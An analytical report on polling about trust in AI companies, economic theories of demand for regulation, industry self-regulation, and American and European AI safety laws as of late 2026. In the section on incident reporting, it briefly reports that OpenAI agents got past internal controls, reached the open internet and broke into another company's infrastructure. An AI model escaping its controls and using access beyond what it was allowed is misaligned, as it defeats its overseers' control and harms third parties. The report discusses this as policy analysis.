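Polls about named executives can record unfamiliarity as distrust. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) describes a CNBC and Generation Lab survey of Americans aged 18 to 34. More than three in four did not trust Dario Amodei to act responsibly with AI, and roughly 70% distrusted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. TechSpot, apparently describing the same poll, reports that 24% trusted Amodei. Trust and distrust in him add up to about 100%, which leaves almost no room for "don't know". But when Morning Consult let adults say they had no opinion of Anthropic, 73% did. Many of the young people who "distrust" Amodei have probably never heard of him, so the poll is weak evidence that they trust him less than Altman.

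Chatbot use has grown despite low trust in AI companies. According to Pew, the share of US adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, though the true rise may be somewhat different because Pew changed the wording of the question. Confidence in companies did not change. AP-NORC (2026) found that daily use rose from 6% to 11% in two years and that people had become more confident in information from AI. Even so, 52% expected AI to do more harm than good to society over the next decade, while 14% expected more good than harm.

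These answers are consistent, because a person who asks a chatbot to rewrite an email can read the result and discard it if it is bad, but cannot check how a company protects its models from theft. Distrust still keeps some people from using chatbots. Among those who don't use them, 45% told Pew that doubt about the accuracy of the information was a major reason, and 54% cited concern about how companies would use their personal data.

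### Differences between countries

Distrust is much weaker in most of the world than in the United States. Morning Consult tracks trust in ChatGPT in 28 countries, and in early 2026 net trust ranged from +80 in Nigeria and +73 in India to +7 in Australia and +3 in Canada. The average for the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia was about 30 points below the average for the other countries.

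British opinion looks fairly similar to American opinion. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reports that three in five Britons are not fans of the large AI companies. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* adds that tobacco and gambling companies are far more unpopular. In Morning Consult's American data, AI is the tenth most distrusted of 198 types of business among people who know the brands, behind tobacco, dating apps and prescription medicines and just ahead of social media.

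Trust in governments to regulate AI varies as widely. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of data on AI, reports that 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed. The average was 54%, and Singapore was highest at 81%. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, against 37% for the United States and 27% for China. American developers therefore can't count on US regulation to earn them much trust abroad.

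The largest of the international surveys measured trust in AI rather than in its developers, and an employee can trust AI to draft a report without having any view of the company that trained it. Researchers at the University of Melbourne, with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries and found that 53% of employees trusted AI for work. They measured this by asking whether people relied on AI's output in decisions and felt comfortable giving it information. The share was between 40% and 48% in most of North America and Europe, and far higher in India, China and Nigeria. The survey was online, and the Nigerian respondents were more urban and better educated than Nigerians in general, but the researchers say the differences between countries remain after they adjust for age and education.

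In spring 2025, the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries. About 48% agreed that they trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data, almost the same share as a year earlier. This question is the closest thing in Stanford HAI's collection to a cross-country measure of trust in companies.

### Whether trust follows conduct

Net trust in OpenAI's main product is 77 points higher in Nigeria than in Canada. Over the year to April 2026, it rose by about 10 points in India and fell by 6.5 in Australia. OpenAI has only one record, so opinions of the company would be roughly similar everywhere if the public based its trust on how developers behave. People in different countries hear about different parts of that record, and local laws and news may affect how they judge it. Still, most of a gap as large as the one between Nigeria and Canada must come from something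 other than OpenAI's conduct.

Comparing companies within the United States is a better way to test whether conduct affects trust. The table lists the Future of Life Institute's safety grades beside Morning Consult's trust figures. Net trust is misleading for little-known companies, because a company nobody has heard of scores zero, so the third column gives the share who trust the company among people with an opinion of it. Those shares are approximate, especially for xAI, because they are calculated from rounded figures.

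| Company or brand | Safety grade, July 2026 | Trust among US adults with an opinion, March–April 2026 | No opinion | Change in net trust, April 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 65% | 73% | +1.4 |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | 58% | 44% | −2.2 |
| Google (Gemini) | C (2.01) | 72% | 47% | +6.0 |
| Meta (Meta AI) | D+ (1.32) | 56% | 32% | −5.0 |
| xAI | F (0.65) | 45% | 80% | −5.5 |
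| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | 50% | 68% | −1.5 |

The two rankings are similar apart from Google, which the public trusts most and the institute's experts rank third. Two unrelated rankings of six companies would match at least this well about one time in 20, so there may be a real connection, but safety need not be the reason for it. Americans may distrust DeepSeek because it is Chinese, and Gemini probably benefits from decades of familiarity with Google. The minority who have an opinion of Anthropic are also probably not typical. They may well be richer and more interested in technology, and Morning Consult finds that Americans earning over $100,000 trust AI brands far more than those earning under $50,000.

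The changes over time fit the companies' records less well. Google gained the most trust in a year when British lawmakers accused it of breaking its promises over the late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic's gain of 1.4 points may be sampling error. Morning Consult surveys between 700 and 5,000 people a month about each brand in each country, and even with 5,000, a difference of about two points could arise by chance. In the same year, Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment and refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model. One might have lowered trust and the other raised it, and a yearly figure can't separate the two effects.

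The Pentagon dispute comes closest to a clear before-and-after test of public trust. In a Morning Consult (2026) poll of 1,976 US adults on February 25, two days before Anthropic lost the contract, 47% thought penalising the company would be government overreach and 29% thought it necessary for national security. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States that Saturday. Digiday cites data showing that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% after OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon. It also reports that online discussion was already more positive about Anthropic than about OpenAI before the deal, and that Anthropic's image improved further afterwards.

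Some people seemed to reward Anthropic for keeping a costly promise, or at least to punish its rival. But downloads and online comments come from the people who care most, and the dispute gave Claude a lot of free publicity. Some of the new users may have been angry with the president rather than impressed by Anthropic. None of these figures measures whether the wider public became more willing to depend on the company.

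No published survey appears to have measured trust in a developer shortly before and after a disclosed safety failure, the dismissal of a safety researcher or a change to a safety framework. Morning Consult surveys people daily and may already have the data to do this, but its report gives monthly figures only for the industry as a whole. Net trust in the industry peaked at about 12 in October 2025 and fell to 8.5 by April 2026. Laughlin notes that the start of the decline coincided with news of layoffs blamed on AI, harm to chatbot users' mental health, breaches of privacy and the spread of deepfakes. These are plausible causes, but the timing doesn't establish which of them mattered, and layoffs have little to do with whether a developer keeps its safety promises.

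Party loyalty explains at least part of the recent change in trust. Democrats' net trust in AI brands fell from above 12 in October to 7.4 in April, while Republicans' stayed near 18. The Washington Times (2026) reports that in another survey of company reputations, the two parties viewed AI companies about equally in 2024. John Gerzema, whose firm ran that survey, told Axios (2026) that every AI company in it except Anthropic had "shifted to the right". Members of both parties could see the same conduct, but they may have disagreed about whether it was good, as they probably would about refusing the Pentagon, or they may have followed their party's leaders. In Gallup's results, however, trust fell most among Republicans, from 41% to 35%, though they remained the most trusting group.

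People say that developers' conduct would affect their trust. In Morning Consult's *Why Consumer AI’s Adoption Story Has Outrun Its Reputation*, 44% said safety guardrails would increase their trust, more than chose any other measure, and only 13% said the same of an endorsement from a brand they trusted. But what people say would change their minds is a poor guide to what does, and few follow the developers closely. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 53% said they knew "just some" or "hardly anything" about AI itself. They probably know even less about which company dropped a pause pledge or published a report late. Most people's ratings of a developer are therefore weak evidence of how it has behaved.

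## How distrust creates demand for regulation

Americans largely support regulating AI despite their low confidence in the government as its regulator. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll published on September 30, found that 86% of adults supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% were opposed. Economists had already found the same combination of attitudes in other industries and tried to explain it.

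### Why people who distrust officials still want rules

*Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) models a society in which everyone grows up either honest or dishonest. Each person can open a business that produces something worth between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A dishonest person's business also harms everyone else, for instance by polluting. The harm, e, is greater than 1, so it always outweighs the value of what the business produces.

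People vote on whether to require an official's permission to open a business. The officials come from the same population, so some are dishonest too, and officials cannot tell which applicants are honest. An honest official refuses everyone to be safe. A dishonest official sells permission for a bribe of ½, the most profitable price, which honest applicants refuse to pay.

If α is the share of people who are honest, society's total output minus the harm is:

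- without regulation: ½ − (1 − α)e
- with regulation: ½(1 − α)²(¾ − e)

The first formula omits the model's very small productivity bonus for honest people. In the second, (1 − α)² is the chance that a dishonest applicant meets a dishonest official, which is the only way a business can open. Half of those applicants can afford the bribe, and their businesses produce ¾ on average.

Suppose the harm is 1.5. If nobody is honest, the total is −1 without regulation and about −0.4 with it. The officials are corrupt, but the bribes they demand keep half of the harmful businesses from opening. Aghion and colleagues write that "Government is bad, but business is worse." A complete ban on private business would bring the total to 0, so people want even stricter control than they have. If everyone is honest, the total is +½ without regulation and 0 with it, and nobody wants regulation. Voters choose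 regulation when fewer than about 63% of people are honest.

The switching point depends on the size of the harm. If a dishonest business did harm of 10 instead of 1.5, voters would want regulation unless at least about 95% of people were honest. People who trust most businesses can therefore still want strict rules if one bad business could do enough damage.

Regulation also affects honesty in the model, because families decide whether to raise honest children based on the society they expect. Without regulation, honest and dishonest people earn the same from business, so the small bonus for honesty leads families to choose it. With regulation, honest people never get to open a business. When everyone else is dishonest, a dishonest person can expect to earn ⅜, two-thirds of it from taking bribes as an official. Families then choose dishonesty, which keeps both distrust and support for regulation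 high. A society can get stuck in either state. The honest state depends on the small bonus, which is a weakness of the model, though Aghion and colleagues get similar results when they assume that honest people gain by cooperating.

### The evidence from countries

To test the model, Aghion and colleagues used the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries whether most people can be trusted. Across 57 countries, distrust accounted for about a third of the variation in how many steps the law requires to open a business. It accounted for 11% of the variation in how strictly the law regulates employment. The pattern also held for distrust of companies and civil servants, and it remained after adjusting for income, education and population.

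They then compared people within the same country. Those with no confidence at all in major companies scored 0.2 points higher on a ten-point scale of support for the government taking responsibility for people's welfare. Those with no confidence in civil servants supported this about as much as everyone else. In a 2006 survey of formerly communist countries, people who distrusted the government were three percentage points more likely than others to say that a planned economy might be preferable to a market one. For people who distrusted foreign companies, the difference was eight points. These effects are small, but they match the model's least obvious prediction, that people who distrust the government don't want less of it.

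The evidence that regulation lowers trust is weaker. Aghion and colleagues studied formerly communist countries, where trust was low and governments went from banning nearly all private business to allowing it under rules that officials could often be bribed to bend. Between 1990 and 2000, distrust of civil servants rose by about 12 points more in these countries than in the rich countries used for comparison. Distrust of companies and of other people also rose more, but the differences could be due to chance. Trust fell as governments loosened their control, so this is evidence about corrupt permits more than about regulation in general.

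The cross-country figures also cannot establish causation. That would require something that changed trust without directly changing regulation, or the reverse, and Aghion and colleagues found nothing suitable. For example, European colonisers imposed legal systems that shaped regulation, but they may also have brought attitudes that affected trust. Among poor countries alone, the link between distrust and regulation disappears.

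The first half of the theory seems easier to apply to AI than the second. A public that suspects developers of hiding dangers has a reason to want rules, even from a government it rates poorly. But the vicious circle requires officials whose decisions reward dishonest companies. An AI regulator that treated companies alike would not create such a circle, but one that approved models from companies with good political connections and held up the rest could, even without taking bribes.

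### When voluntary promises reduce the demand for law

Companies can also reduce the demand for regulation by restraining themselves, or by appearing to. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this in experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials. When companies set up fairly modest voluntary programmes to protect the environment, all three groups became less inclined to seek stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined.

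This response from activists and officials is striking because they should be harder to reassure than the average voter. If the programmes were weak, the companies gained a lot of goodwill for little effort. But the response may have been reasonable, because a voluntary programme that removes most of the harm leaves less for a law to do, and a law costs money to write and enforce. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a theoretical paper in the *Review of Economic Studies*, describes a trade-off in which the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delay. Delay does more harm in an industry whose products change greatly within a year.

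The experiments were about the environment, so applying them to AI takes some inference. The White House commitments look like the kind of programme that works best, because most of the leading American developers joined. If voters and officials responded as they did in the experiments, those commitments reduced pressure for a law even though nobody was checking whether the companies kept them.

The same reasoning suggests that companies lose some of this protection when they withdraw promises, as four large developers did when they weakened their pledges to pause. Companies also have a reason to act together, because one careful company can't reassure people who are worried about the least careful one. An industry that wants to avoid regulation therefore needs its least careful companies to sign up too, and the easiest way to get them to sign is to ask for little.

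### What people want for AI

In the largest experiment on public preferences about AI rules, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. They first asked whether AI requires regulation. The average answer was 5.3 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and every country's average was above the midpoint.

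They then showed each person nine pairs of imaginary proposals, three pairs each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in war, and asked which proposal in each pair the person preferred. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to promote innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Lundgren and Tallberg varied these features at random, which let them measure how much each one changed people's choices.

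People were 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if its aim was safety. Government authorship and international scope each added about three points. The table gives the results by country, and an asterisk marks differences small enough to be due to chance.

| Country | Agreement that AI requires regulation (1–7) | Safety over innovation (points) | Governments over technology firms (points) | International over national (points) |
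|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | +1.3* | +10.5 | −4.0 |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | +22.2 | +5.2 | +3.4 |
| United States | 5.40 | +16.8 | +2.8 | +0.4* |
| Germany | 5.30 | +21.0 | +5.7 | +4.2 |
| Brazil | 5.28 | +9.3 | −2.6 | +4.6 |
| South Africa | 5.07 | +14.2 | −3.0* | +7.0 |
| India | 4.77 | +3.0* | +1.6* | +5.4 |

Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by technology firms, and South Africans may have too. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people turn to private bodies where they think the state is poorly equipped to govern complex technology. This preference conflicts with a simple reading of Aghion's model, in which people choose government control however bad the government is. Other features of the two countries could also explain the preference.

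The participants came from online panels, and about 39% failed a difficult test of whether they were reading carefully. The results hardly changed when Lundgren and Tallberg left those people out.

Lundgren and Tallberg found no sign that people who trust technology companies want less AI regulation, as we would expect if distrust of companies drove the demand for it. People with high trust in these companies agreed slightly more strongly than people with low trust that AI requires regulation. The difference was 0.13 points on the seven-point scale, which chance could explain (p of about 0.10). In a second analysis, which counted only whether people agreed at all, the high-trust group's odds of agreeing were about 30% higher, and chance is a less likely explanation (p of about 0.02).

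Both analyses compared people who saw AI as equally risky, which could hide an indirect effect of distrust. People who distrust technology companies tend to see AI as riskier. People who saw AI as very risky supported regulation by 0.63 points more than those who saw little risk. Distrust might therefore increase demand for rules by making AI seem more dangerous. But even without any adjustment, the correlation between trusting technology companies and supporting regulation was 0.04, close to zero. This may be partly because some people pick high numbers on every scale, which would make trust and support for regulation appear to rise together.

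Trust seems to affect who people think should write the rules. People with high trust in technology companies still slightly preferred government rules, but less strongly than people with low trust did. People with high trust in their government preferred government rules more strongly. Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned these comparisons, and they asked about trust only after the experiment, so the results are tentative.

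The Quinnipiac poll also suggests that some people who trust AI companies want AI rules too. It found that 24% of Americans had at least some trust in the companies' leaders, while only 14% opposed independent safety standards or gave no opinion. Even if all 14% trusted the leaders, at least two in five of those who trusted them would still have supported the standards.

This is easier to understand if the harm in Aghion's model is large. When one careless company could cause a disaster, even people who think most companies are careful have a reason to want rules for all of them. If a developer earned more public trust, people might then still want AI regulated but be more willing to let companies help write the rules.

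Distrust of institutions can also affect people's view of AI itself. Flanders and Nungsari analysed answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries and territories to the question of whether AI is good or bad for humanity. General optimism about science and technology best predicted a favourable answer. Trust was a weaker predictor, and the kind of trust that mattered varied by country. In their account, people may welcome AI because they trust institutions to govern it, or because they distrust human institutions and hope that machines will be less corrupt. Their data cannot show whether either happens, and they did not ask about regulation. But if the second explanation is common anywhere, distrust of government there would make people keener on AI and perhaps less keen for officials to control it.

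### Rules for people who trust neither side

Many people distrust both technology companies and government. In Lundgren and Tallberg's data, trust in the two had a correlation of 0.44, so people who distrust one tend to distrust the other. Rules from either one do little to reassure someone who distrusts both. This may be one reason why people's choices depended much less on who wrote a proposal than on what it aimed to do.

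Some rules require more trust in their enforcers than others. In Aghion's model, the problem is officials who decide case by case and can't tell good applicants from bad ones. A law that lets an official judge in private whether an AI model is safe enough to release would have the same weakness, because the public would have to trust the official's honesty and skill. People need less trust if several independent bodies test the model and publish their findings, or if anyone the model harms can take the developer to court, because a cover-up would then require more people to cooperate.

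A complete ban takes even less judgement to enforce, since an inspector only has to check whether anyone is doing the forbidden thing. This helps explain why low-trust voters in the model would like one, although it also stops honest businesses. When Quinnipiac University offered Americans four options for the pace of AI development, 30% said companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% favoured slowing down.

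The word "independent" probably helped the safety standards win 86% support in the same poll, because it suggests that neither companies nor politicians would be in charge. But the question did not specify who would write or enforce the standards. Some respondents may have imagined a federal agency and others a group of scientists, so some of that support would probably disappear once a bill named the body. A better test would describe the same standard to everyone and vary who checks compliance, as Lundgren and Tallberg varied who writes the rules.

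Party loyalty may affect which kind of rules people prefer. A Democrat who wants strict rules but distrusts the current administration has reason to prefer rules that a president cannot waive, and a Republican may feel the same after the next change of government. Rules that give the executive little discretion could therefore appeal to both, but would be harder to update as the technology changed.

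### Whether demand changes the law

Public demand for regulation tends to be higher where there is more regulation. Aghion and colleagues compared about 20 countries and found that public support for government control of wages accounted for 39% of the variation in how strict employment law was. Legislators may have given voters what they wanted, but voters may also have grown used to the rules they lived under. In surveys from the 1990s, after communism had ended, 92% of Russians and 82% of East Germans still wanted the government to control wages.

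American and German opinions on AI regulation differ much too little to account for the difference between American and European policy. Lundgren and Tallberg found that the most popular combination was international rules that governments write to protect safety, which they consider close to the European Union's AI Act. The least popular was national rules that technology firms write to promote innovation, which they consider close to the current American approach. Their estimates imply that Americans would choose a proposal of the most popular kind about 60% of the time and one of the least popular kind about 40% of the time, compared with about 65% and 35% for Germans.

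These preferences are mild, so American legislators may lose few votes by backing lighter rules than voters would like. When people in the seven countries rated the proposals one at a time, the most popular kind averaged about 4.8 out of 7 and the least popular about 4.5, which still indicates more support than opposition.

Legislators also spend much of their time with people whose views are not typical. Lundgren and Tallberg compared people who had high incomes, a university-level education and professional or managerial jobs with people who had none of these. When a proposal aimed at safety, the first group's chance of choosing it rose by 8.5 percentage points less than the second group's. But the first group had a stronger preference for government rules over company rules. If legislators listen mainly to people like these, they will probably favor government regulation that gives more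 weight to innovation than the wider public wants.

Companies can influence officials without changing public opinion. In the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, voluntary programmes made government officials less inclined to seek stricter rules. Officials who respond this way might decide against a popular law because they believe the industry is already dealing with the problem.

A serious AI accident could make the demand for regulation harder to ignore. Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI with nuclear power, where dramatic events have strongly affected what rules people want. An AI accident may not shift opinion much, though, since even Chernobyl did so only modestly. Because 86% of Americans already favour independent standards, an accident could add few supporters, but it could make existing supporters care enough to vote on the issue.

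## How much trust different laws place in developers

An AI law can let developers write their own safety standards, check their own compliance and choose what to report, or it can give some or nearly all of these decisions to outsiders. The table lists the main American and European rules in order, starting with the one that relies most on developers' word.

| Rule | Status, December 2026 | Who writes the safety standard | Who checks | After a breach |
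|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | The companies | The companies and an outside auditor | No penalty |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Each developer, for itself | State officials, mostly from developers' reports | Fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| European Union's AI Act | In force | The law in outline, each developer in detail | The European Commission, which can test models | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or loss of market access |
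| Three bills in the US Congress | Proposed | Varies by bill | A new federal regulator | The government could block the model |

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which takes its name from the administration's new official term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies with frontier models should set up:

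1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They should also stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

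The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, so they will write the rules they follow. None of the four layers sets a level of danger at which a company must withhold a model.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the administration announced no way of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In October Trump named the leaders of a "Super Intelligence Force", including the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The Force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it cannot itself fine a company or stop a release. It has met the six companies and set a deadline for an external auditor (The Jerusalem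 Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

In the voluntary commitments of 2023, companies agreed to let outsiders help test their models. The accord adds an outside audit of the companies' own controls, but the auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, and none of the four layers requires the company to show the findings to the public or the government. A company could release a model after a damning audit without outsiders learning of the findings. Microsoft and Amazon signed the 2023 commitments but not the accord, and no Chinese developer signed the accord.

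The people involved disagree about whether the accord is a first step towards law or a substitute for it. Its text says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the job as done (Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If officials come to share Sacks's view, the accord may reduce the pressure for a law, as voluntary environmental programmes did in the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues.

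### Two industries that policed themselves

The American chemical industry tried something similar after a gas leak at a plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Its trade association made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution. But in the early years no outsider checked whether they did, and the association expelled no one for ignoring the codes.

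King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions data that American plants must report to the government. Companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. Being recognised for good conduct is most valuable to companies with poor reputations, so a programme that gives this recognition without requiring good conduct will tend to attract companies that don't deserve it.

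Responsible Care had a better record on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, found that taking part in the programme reduced accidents at members' plants. This is probably because an explosion is expensive for the company that has it, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. AI developers may likewise regulate themselves fairly well to prevent failures that embarrass them or lose them customers, but less well to prevent harm that falls mainly on other people.

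The American nuclear industry built a much stronger system. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and all of them joined. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how teams of experts, some on loan from other power companies, regularly inspected and graded each plant against the institute's standards. The institute kept the grades from the public but announced them at a private meeting of the companies' chief executives, where the head of a badly run plant had to sit among his peers. Poor grades could also raise a company's insurance premiums.

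Even this peer pressure sometimes worked only after a regulator had shown that it would close a plant. The institute criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down because operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then told the company that its recovery plan was inadequate, and the company's top executives soon left.

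Rees's title refers to power companies' belief that another serious accident anywhere could end nuclear power everywhere, which gave each of them a reason to care about the worst-run plant. AI developers have a similar but weaker reason, because a disaster at one company could bring strict rules for all. But the power companies mostly served separate regions, so they lost little by showing one another their weaknesses, while an AI developer that did this would help its closest competitors. The accord also lacks graded inspections, an insurer that charges careless members more, and a regulator that can shut anything down, so it looks more like Responsible Care with an auditor than like the nuclear institute.

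### Transparency laws in three states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) turns some of developers' former promises into legal duties. Each large developer still writes its own safety framework, but must publish and follow it. The law applies to companies with more than $500 million in revenue and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). Companies must also update their frameworks every year, send regulators quarterly summaries and report serious incidents (Brookings, *What is California's AI safety law*).

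SB 53 is based on the idea of "trust but verify", a phrase from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state commissioned. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of how to put SB 53 into practice, explains the reasoning. Because AI changes so fast, legislators risk locking in bad rules if they act early and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. California therefore lets the companies, which have most of the expertise, design the safety measures, but makes them disclose the evidence. Government bodies can then check the companies' claims, and legislators can use what they learn to write better rules later.

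SB 53 makes it illegal for a developer to ignore the framework it publishes, which before 2026 was only a voluntary commitment. But the law does little to stop a developer from setting a low standard, or from lowering it later, as long as it publishes the change and gives its reasons. For example, a developer can openly make a revision like Anthropic's looser threshold for novel weapons. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the legislature weakened the bill after industry lobbying and traded away safety and liability provisions.

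The fines are also tiny for companies of this size. In September, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding, 30,000 times the maximum fine for one violation. Any deterrent effect probably comes more from the bad publicity and lawsuits that an official finding would bring than from the fine.

A year after SB 53 passed, there is more evidence of its gaps than of its effect on safety. Two think tanks with different outlooks have judged it a reasonable beginning. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, which generally favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The Carnegie report calls SB 53 "a critical first step" but asks California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, ensure it learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for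 AI that fully automates AI research.

The problem with incidents comes partly from how the law defines them. Developers must report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, although they must report some deception by a model even without death or injury. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had got past internal controls, reached the open internet and broken into the infrastructure of another AI company, Hugging Face. An event like that could be a serious warning and still not have to be reported. Merken and Scarcella found no general federal duty to disclose dangerous behaviour that a company discovers in testing.

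The legal definition of a frontier model is also starting to fail. California and New York cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Critics of an earlier California bill warned that a fixed threshold could miss smaller models that more efficient training makes dangerous (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) has since disclosed that the company trained most of the models it released this year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If officials count operations the same way Anthropic does, some of the world's most capable models fall outside the definition.

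New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. It also allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations and creates an office to oversee developers. The office may matter more than the larger fines, because the public won't gain much from the reports unless someone reads them.

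California may soon rely less on developers' assurances. On December 7, legislators introduced two bills. AB 1 would build on SB 53, and SB 27 would limit how fast companies can advance AI. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) endorses both bills but expects "very good objections" to the main provisions of SB 27.

### The European Union's powers

The European Union's AI Act also has developers write much of their own safety framework, but its regulator does not have to accept their test results. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself and restrict their access to the European market, according to The Next Web. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

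The EU AI Act sets general duties for developers of the most capable models. They must test the models, reduce serious risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. Independent experts drafted a code of practice that fills in the detail, and a company can sign it or show that it meets the duties another way. The threshold for these duties is 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the Commission can add models below it based on their capabilities (Third Way's *What are frontier AI models*). This flexibility makes the European definition less likely to become obsolete.

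The European fines could change a company's decisions where the Californian ones probably would not. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could earn an extra €20 million by skipping a safety test and releasing a model a week early, with a 10% chance of being caught. The maximum European fine would be €600 million, so the expected fine would be up to €60 million, three times the gain. In California the expected fine would be about $100,000. The example is hypothetical, and the Commission might impose far less than the maximum. Even the maximum fine would not outweigh the gain if the chance of being caught fell to about 3%.

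The chance of detection depends partly on what developers report. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the duty to report depends on the definition of a serious incident, which is uncertain. OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software. It has not said whether it told the Commission's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. The Commission has strong powers to investigate, but it may have to rely on the developer or the news to learn that an incident has happened.

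### The proposals in Congress

Members of the US Congress have put forward three major proposals that would rely less on developers than any current American law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

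The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would let the regulator test and block models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards, so developers would still have much of the say over what counts as safe practice. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. It would also let the government demand limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

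None of the three was law in early December, and the SAFE AI Act was only a discussion draft with one Republican backer. A new Congress begins on January 3, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft that would override state laws on AI model development for three years, has not been formally introduced either, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework proposed by July but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws.

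Requiring approval before release places the least trust in the developer and the most in the regulator. An understaffed regulator might approve whatever the developer's own tests supported, and the public would then see an official approval that rested on the developer's judgement. A politically biased regulator could delay a disfavoured company's release, which is the kind of case-by-case discretion that causes the harm in Aghion's model. Published criteria and a right of appeal to a court would reduce both dangers.

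Anthropic has drafted a bill that would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to block a release that posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, credits the company with proposing a test that a court can enforce, but warns that regulated companies tend to set standards they can meet. Whether the power is ever used could depend on the meaning of "imminent", because few of the dangers that worry AI researchers would look imminent to a judge before a model's release.

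### Checking claims after the fact

Existing laws let officials punish a developer for making false claims about safety, even if no law required it to be safe. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, which could include hiding known security weaknesses or making inaccurate claims about safeguards. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reports. The subpoenas do not establish that either company misled anyone.

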